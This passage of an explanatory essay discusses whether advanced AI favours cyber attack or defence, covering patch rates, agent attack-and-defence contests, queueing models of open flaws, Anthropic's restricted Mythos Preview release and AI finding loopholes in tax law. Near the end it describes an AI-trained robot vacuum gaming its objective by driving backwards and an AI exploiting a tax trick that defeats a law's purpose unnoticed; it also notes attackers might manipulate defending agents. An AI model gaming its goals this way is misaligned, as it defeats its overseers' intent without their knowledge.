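Software makers have moved much faster, and by September 2026 they were issuing patches at record rates. Horne said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that AI was helping people find and fix them faster than ever. The developers of Linux, the widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

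Chismon's argument helps explain why this part of defence went so well. An agent looking for flaws gets the same clear signal as an attacker, because it can test whether its exploit works, and it can do so on a copy of the program, where a mistake harms nobody. A large vendor can also spread the cost over millions of customers, while each customer must pay to defend its own network.

On 3 November, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the discoveries of new flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a rise in AI-assisted attacks. The two reports are compatible, because an agent that finds a forgotten key or guesses a weak password doesn't need a newly discovered flaw.

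Remediation time runs from the discovery of a flaw until the fix is on every system that needs it. A patch protects only those who install it, and until they do, published details of the flaw can help attackers. Adkins and colleagues mention a research team that could quickly reproduce hundreds of flaws from public information. Record patching by vendors may therefore do little for a trailing-edge organisation, which could receive updates faster than its few staff can install them.

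### Contests between AI agents

Adkins and colleagues speculate that an organisation could shorten remediation time by having its own agents find and patch flaws in the software it runs, without waiting for the vendor. They admit that such patches might be wrong or incompatible with other software, and that it is unclear who would be liable.

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents are better at this kind of patching or at breaking in. They entered agents in 23 attack-and-defence contests, in which each side tries to break into the other's system while protecting its own. Defending agents patched a flaw in 54.3 per cent of cases, while attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3 per cent. But a patch counted as a success even if it broke the service it was meant to protect. When the service also had to keep running, the defenders' success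 rate fell to 23.9 per cent, and when they had to prevent every intrusion, it fell to 15.2 per cent. Neither figure differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3 per cent.

The researchers had a stake in the outcome. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops the software behind the agents, and the researchers urge defenders to adopt open-source tools of this kind. The sample is also small, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two sides were equal.

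Both sides in the contests had the same technology from the start, and defenders didn't need a board's approval to use it. The defenders had no clear disadvantage, which suggests that much of their delay in real life is organisational. But boards also have a sound technical reason for caution. More than half of the defenders' apparent successes disappeared once the service had to keep running, and such an agent could do more harm to a company's payroll system than an intruder would. Quicker approval wouldn't solve this problem until the agents make fewer mistakes.

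Defenders didn't need an AI agent to stop most of the autumn attacks, though. The NCSC judged that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Any IT department can delete a forgotten access key, provided somebody has the time and the responsibility to look for it.

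## Does advanced AI favour attack or defence, and for how long?

Defenders can start using a technology later than attackers and still gain more from it in the end. The security gap is the time defenders take to catch up, whereas the offence-defence balance is a comparison of the two sides' costs. Suppose attackers start using a new AI tool in January and a cheap defence against it comes out a year later. Defence may then cost less than attack, but companies will already have had a year of break-ins.

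The costs of attack and defence are hard to compare. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) notes that published estimates for the cost of an offensive operation differ by a factor of a million. Other writers use "balance" to mean the amount of damage, the power to threaten, or the risk of war. Lohn therefore thinks it more useful to ask which way AI will shift the balance than which side has the advantage now.

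### Why more investment can help attackers first

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled how land invasions and cyberattacks that exploit software flaws change when attackers and defenders both invest more. In both cases, growing investment favoured attackers when total investment was low and defenders once it was high enough.

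A simplified example shows why this can happen with software. Suppose that a program has 1,000 flaws, that each side has the same chance *p* of finding any one of them, and that defenders fix everything they find. Attackers can use only the flaws that they have found and defenders have missed. If the two sides search independently, then on average

usable flaws = 1,000 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

When each side finds 10 per cent of the flaws, attackers can use 90 of them. They can use 250 at 50 per cent, 90 again at 90 per cent, and about 10 at 99 per cent. The number rises and then falls because extra searching at first leads attackers mostly to flaws that nobody has fixed, but later most of the flaws they find have already been fixed.

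The result changes if the two sides don't search independently. Lohn imagines a strong defending agent that deals with a million weaknesses and a weak attacking agent that finds only a thousand. If each finds weaknesses at random from a large pool, the attacker needs just one outside the defender's million. But if the defender finds everything the attacker does, the attacker has nothing left to exploit. It therefore matters whether different AI models tend to find the same weaknesses.

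Whether defenders fix what they find matters even more. If they fix only half, attackers can use 1,000 × *p* × (1 − *p*/2) flaws, which rises with *p* to 500. Better AI then never shifts the balance towards defence, because defenders leave known flaws open.

These calculations treat AI as more of the same kind of effort. In an article for War on the Rocks, Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that new forms of force, such as tanks and phishing emails, often call for new tactics. Both sides discover these tactics partly by trial and error, which limits how much anyone can foresee.

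### How Schneier's forecast developed

Schneier (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, argued that AI could help defence more than attack. He wrote that computers were fast and could work on a huge scale, but people were better at understanding context and telling a real attack from a false alarm. An attacker could launch an automated attack in milliseconds, but defenders needed people to interpret it. If AI took over that work, defence would gain more because it depended more on people. He called AI the most promising technology he had seen for "bringing defense up to par with offense".

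The argument depends on defenders letting AI do the work. Chismon's point about boards that fear a defensive error as much as an attack suggests that defenders will do this more slowly than the technology allows. Schneier also didn't predict a dangerous transition in the 2018 essay, though it had become a large part of his view in 2026.

*Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (CSO, April 2026) set out what Schneier called "an optimistic view". "Instant software" was his term for programs that an AI writes on demand for one user, who may delete them afterwards. Attackers usually can't get a copy of such a program to study, and its flaws may not last long. Developers of commercial software could also have AI search each new version for flaws before release, until no easily findable ones remained.

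Schneier listed several things that could prevent this future. AI was still bad at writing secure code, and he wasn't confident that it would patch flaws as easily as it found them. Attackers might also manipulate the defending agents. Most of these doubts concern the balance between attack and defence, but he also asked how quickly customers would install updates, which concerns the security gap. Large organisations test an update before they install it because a faulty one could break their systems. He suggested that AI could shorten the wait by testing updates on a simulated copy of the organisation's network.

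Later that month, in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Barath Raghavan wrote that AI would favour the "defense eventually, probably", but that "a few years of constant hacks" might come first. Otto (2026) had reported a similar forecast in March, in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*. Both time frames are expert judgements rather than measurements.

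*How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, an essay from May, shows most clearly why Schneier is optimistic about the long term. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had used Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws. It fixed them, so attackers can never use them. Schneier also expects AI to get better at writing secure software, leaving fewer flaws to find.

Schneier's view of the short term is less settled. In an April blog post, *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, he wrote that finding flaws in order to fix them was easier for AI than finding and exploiting them. In May he wrote that finding and exploiting flaws seemed easier than finding and fixing them. Both statements can be true if the April comparison left out the work of fixing the flaws.

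### Systems that nobody can easily patch

Schneier and Raghavan expect the outcome to vary between systems, depending on how easily someone can verify that a suspected flaw is real and then patch it. They expect defence to gain most in phones, browsers and major internet services, where both are easy. A flaw in a web application may be hard to find, but once someone finds it, the company that runs the application can deploy a fix quickly.

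The flaws in a fridge or an industrial controller may be easy to find and fairly easy to verify, but the owner may have no way to install a patch. On large cloud platforms, thousands of services run at the same time and interact, so when an AI finds something suspicious in the code, engineers may be unable to reproduce the fault or rule out a false alarm.

For equipment that can't be patched, Schneier and Raghavan recommend a restrictive firewall that its operator updates constantly. In cloud platforms, they want each component to have only the access it needs, so that an intruder who takes over one can't easily reach the rest. Both measures are old, and neither requires finding every flaw.

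Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from similar facts. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the browser Chrome, can be resilient, but argue that attackers have the advantage in critical infrastructure, where flaws can remain unpatched for years or decades. A power station may be unable to stop for an update, the company that wrote its software may have gone out of business, or other equipment may work only with the old version.

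The damage can also take a long time to repair. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an attack that makes digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that burn out transformers. Replacing a transformer can take years, so a utility that installed a patch the day after the attack could still be short of equipment long afterwards.

They make the same case about biology. An engineered pathogen can copy itself and spread while researchers work on a treatment, and many existing viruses still have no cure. They conclude that governments should restrict AI systems that can help people build biological weapons.

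Much of this argument is about when a defence arrives rather than how much it costs. A vaccine might be cheap per person and still arrive too late. The example of missile defence is closer to a true imbalance between attack and defence, since the United States spent heavily during the Cold War on intercepting nuclear missiles but never got a system that worked well enough. Extra time alone doesn't solve that kind of problem, though it could solve the problem of an old power station if the owner eventually replaces the equipment.

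Lohn collected nine arguments for an attacker's advantage in cyber conflict and nine for a defender's, considered how AI might affect each, and found no single answer. AI could give expertise to criminals who lack it, but it could also do routine security work for small organisations that can't afford specialists. More attacks would give intruders more chances to succeed, but would also give defenders more chances to discover the intruders and trace their equipment.

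Defenders can also stop offering a service they can't protect, and attackers can't take that option away. Lohn gives the example of voting over the internet, which would be convenient but hard to secure. However, if a hospital disconnects its booking system because it fears an attack, patients lose the service even if nobody would have attacked it.

Lohn thinks that writing patches has historically been less of a problem than installing them. AI may therefore help defence most by checking whether an update will disrupt an organisation's other systems. This would do little for flaws in hardware, some of which have no easy patch.

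### Whether equal speed-up helps

Even if AI speeds up both sides equally, attackers may succeed more often. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) treats a system's open flaws as a queue. A flaw joins the queue when somebody creates or discovers it, and leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker first exploits it.

Suppose that 100 flaws are discovered each month and attackers exploit 10 of them before defenders can patch them. If AI doubles the speed of discovery, patching and exploitation, attackers still get to a tenth of the flaws first, because both sides are twice as fast. But 200 flaws are now discovered each month, so attackers exploit 20, and the monthly damage doubles even though each flaw stays open for half as long.

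This can continue only while there are new flaws to find. If a program has 1,200 flaws and nobody adds any, attackers still exploit 120 of them, but in six months instead of twelve. That would fit Schneier's forecast of a bad transition followed by safer software. If AI also helps people write new code faster, the flaws may not run out, and Lohn expects defenders to have more code to protect.

Yun and colleagues model a more complex case, in which defenders divide a fixed budget among more flaws as the queue grows, while attackers have more targets to choose from. Successful exploits can then rise by a larger factor than the speed-up. In data on more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software, they also found that some patches took far longer than most, so the typical patching time can look reassuring even while a few old flaws remain open. In tests on this data, a policy that adjusted the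 patching effort over time cut the average number of open flaws by more than 90 per cent without increasing the total budget.

Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, add that attackers may attract other attackers. They cite a 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a program for managing printers, in which one attacker used hundreds of AI agents. The agents made their first real break-in in under four hours, and the campaign compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

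In their main model, the average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if

attacker growth < defenders' discovery rate, and

attacker growth < patching rate − rate at which new flaws appear.

Attacker growth is the rate at which each active attacker draws in others, minus the rate at which attackers finish and leave. If these rates are 5 and 3 a month, growth is 2, and a discovery rate of 3 is enough to meet the first condition. Suppose AI doubles both the rate at which attackers draw in others and the defenders' discovery rate, but attackers leave at the same rate. Growth is then 10 − 3 = 7 and the discovery rate is 6, so the defenders have fallen behind.

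In the model, the average number of exploits becomes infinite because a few flaws stay open for a very long time and attract ever more attackers. No real flaw produces infinitely many exploits, and Cosandal and colleagues also model attackers who gradually lose interest, which removes this runaway growth. Their result is most useful as a warning that faster patching won't help much if defenders are slow to discover the flaws.

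### When institutions have the technology first

The most capable AI models start inside large companies, which can decide who uses them. No criminal gang could have trained Claude Mythos Preview, for example. This is an important difference from Schneier's original argument, in which a bank robber could buy a car as soon as cars were on sale.

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. It released Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and write working exploits without expert help, only to selected organisations. Under Project Glasswing, these organisations were to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Schneier called the announcement a publicity exercise and suspected that Anthropic also lacked the computing power for a general release, but he agreed that the danger was real.

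In 2025 Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, proposed the term "adaptation buffer" for this kind of interval. She observes that an AI capability is at first expensive and confined to a few developers, then becomes cheaper and spreads. She thinks society should use the time in between to prepare, since trying to prevent the spread for ever is unlikely to work. The buffer gives defenders a head start only if they can use the capability, or prepare for it in some other way, before attackers get it.

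Mythos Preview's head start over other commercial models was short. Schneier wrote that by May, Britain's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general release, comparable to Mythos Preview. The security company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller and cheaper models. One reader of Schneier's blog objected that, as he understood it, those models often reported flaws in code that had none, and Aisle had told them exactly where to look. Finding a known flaw that way is much easier than searching a whole program.

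Open-weight models took longer to catch up. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that they were six to seven months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. If attackers get the capability when the head start ends, then

remaining exposure = remediation time − head start,

or zero if the head start is longer. A browser maker that needs two months to find, fix and distribute a patch is finished well before the open-weight models arrive. Now suppose that a factory owner can fix a flaw only by replacing the controllers, and does so evenly over fifteen years. After six and a half months, fewer than 4 per cent of the controllers are new.

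But the factory owner may not have to wait fifteen years. A firewall could protect the old controllers within weeks if someone at the factory knows which machines need it and has time to set it up. The head start would then be long enough for a well-run factory but too short for many trailing-edge organisations with the same equipment.

Large software companies can also fall behind, because early access to a model that finds flaws doesn't give them more people to fix those flaws. A ProPublica report carried by Techdirt describes a meeting at Microsoft where a manager said that Mythos Preview was finding flaws faster than the company could patch them, and that engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up.

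### Harm that a later fix cannot undo

For some kinds of harm, even a short gap may be too long. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move to new forms of encryption, after AI companies had reported weaknesses in some systems now in use. In a statement quoted in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026), the agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. Suppose a spy records a message today that must stay secret for twenty years, and learns to decrypt it in five years. Even if the sender has moved to stronger encryption by then, the spy can still read the recorded copy.

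The AI companies gave defenders a head start by reporting the weaknesses to the government first. That head start can protect future messages from the new methods of attack. If someone has already recorded messages, the harm depends on whether they ever find a way to read them.

Delay is also dangerous because some harms grow by themselves. Losses from theft may double if the police take twice as long to respond, but an epidemic can grow by much more than that. If infections double every five days, a response that comes 50 days late faces about 1,000 times as many cases. Even a defence that costs less than the attack could fail if it came that late.

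### When the patch is a new law

Schneier also applies his argument beyond computers. *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (Schneier, 2026) treats a tax code as a set of rules with flaws, or loopholes, that accountants and lawyers exploit. He expects AI to find such loopholes in financial regulations and political procedures as well. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he cites research that has already used language models to identify what the researchers considered new vulnerabilities in German law.

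In his May essay, Schneier wrote that he was confident major investment banks were secretly searching tax codes with AI, though he offered no evidence. If he is right, the people exploiting this technology are wealthy institutions rather than nimble outlaws, and they can also pay lobbyists to keep a loophole open. A software company normally wants to fix its product and can do so in days, whereas a country usually takes years to amend its tax code, and some legislators may not want to.

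Tax loopholes are also hard to verify. An AI may suggest hundreds of tricks that don't work, so lawyers have to decide which of its suggestions they can defend, and they may be unsure until a court rules. By Schneier and Raghavan's two tests, a tax code is therefore closer to an old industrial controller than to a browser.

Schneier is more worried about AI systems that exploit a loophole without anyone asking them to. In one of his examples, a researcher trained a robot vacuum cleaner not to bump into things, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back. An AI told to reduce a company's tax bill might similarly find a trick that defeats the purpose of the law, and the company might never notice. Nobody has set out to break a rule, so this case is closer to Ogburn's cultural lag than to the security gap, at least until somebody discovers the trick and decides to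 keep using it.

Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* reports Schneier's view that society will need ways to close loopholes as fast as AI finds them, though he isn't sure how they would work. One possibility is to have AI search a bill for loopholes before legislators vote on it, similar to what he recommends for new software. That could prevent some new loopholes, but it wouldn't remove the ones that legislators already know about. Several US administrations have tried to close the carried interest loophole, which investors have used for decades to reduce their taxes, but lobbyists have defeated them each time.
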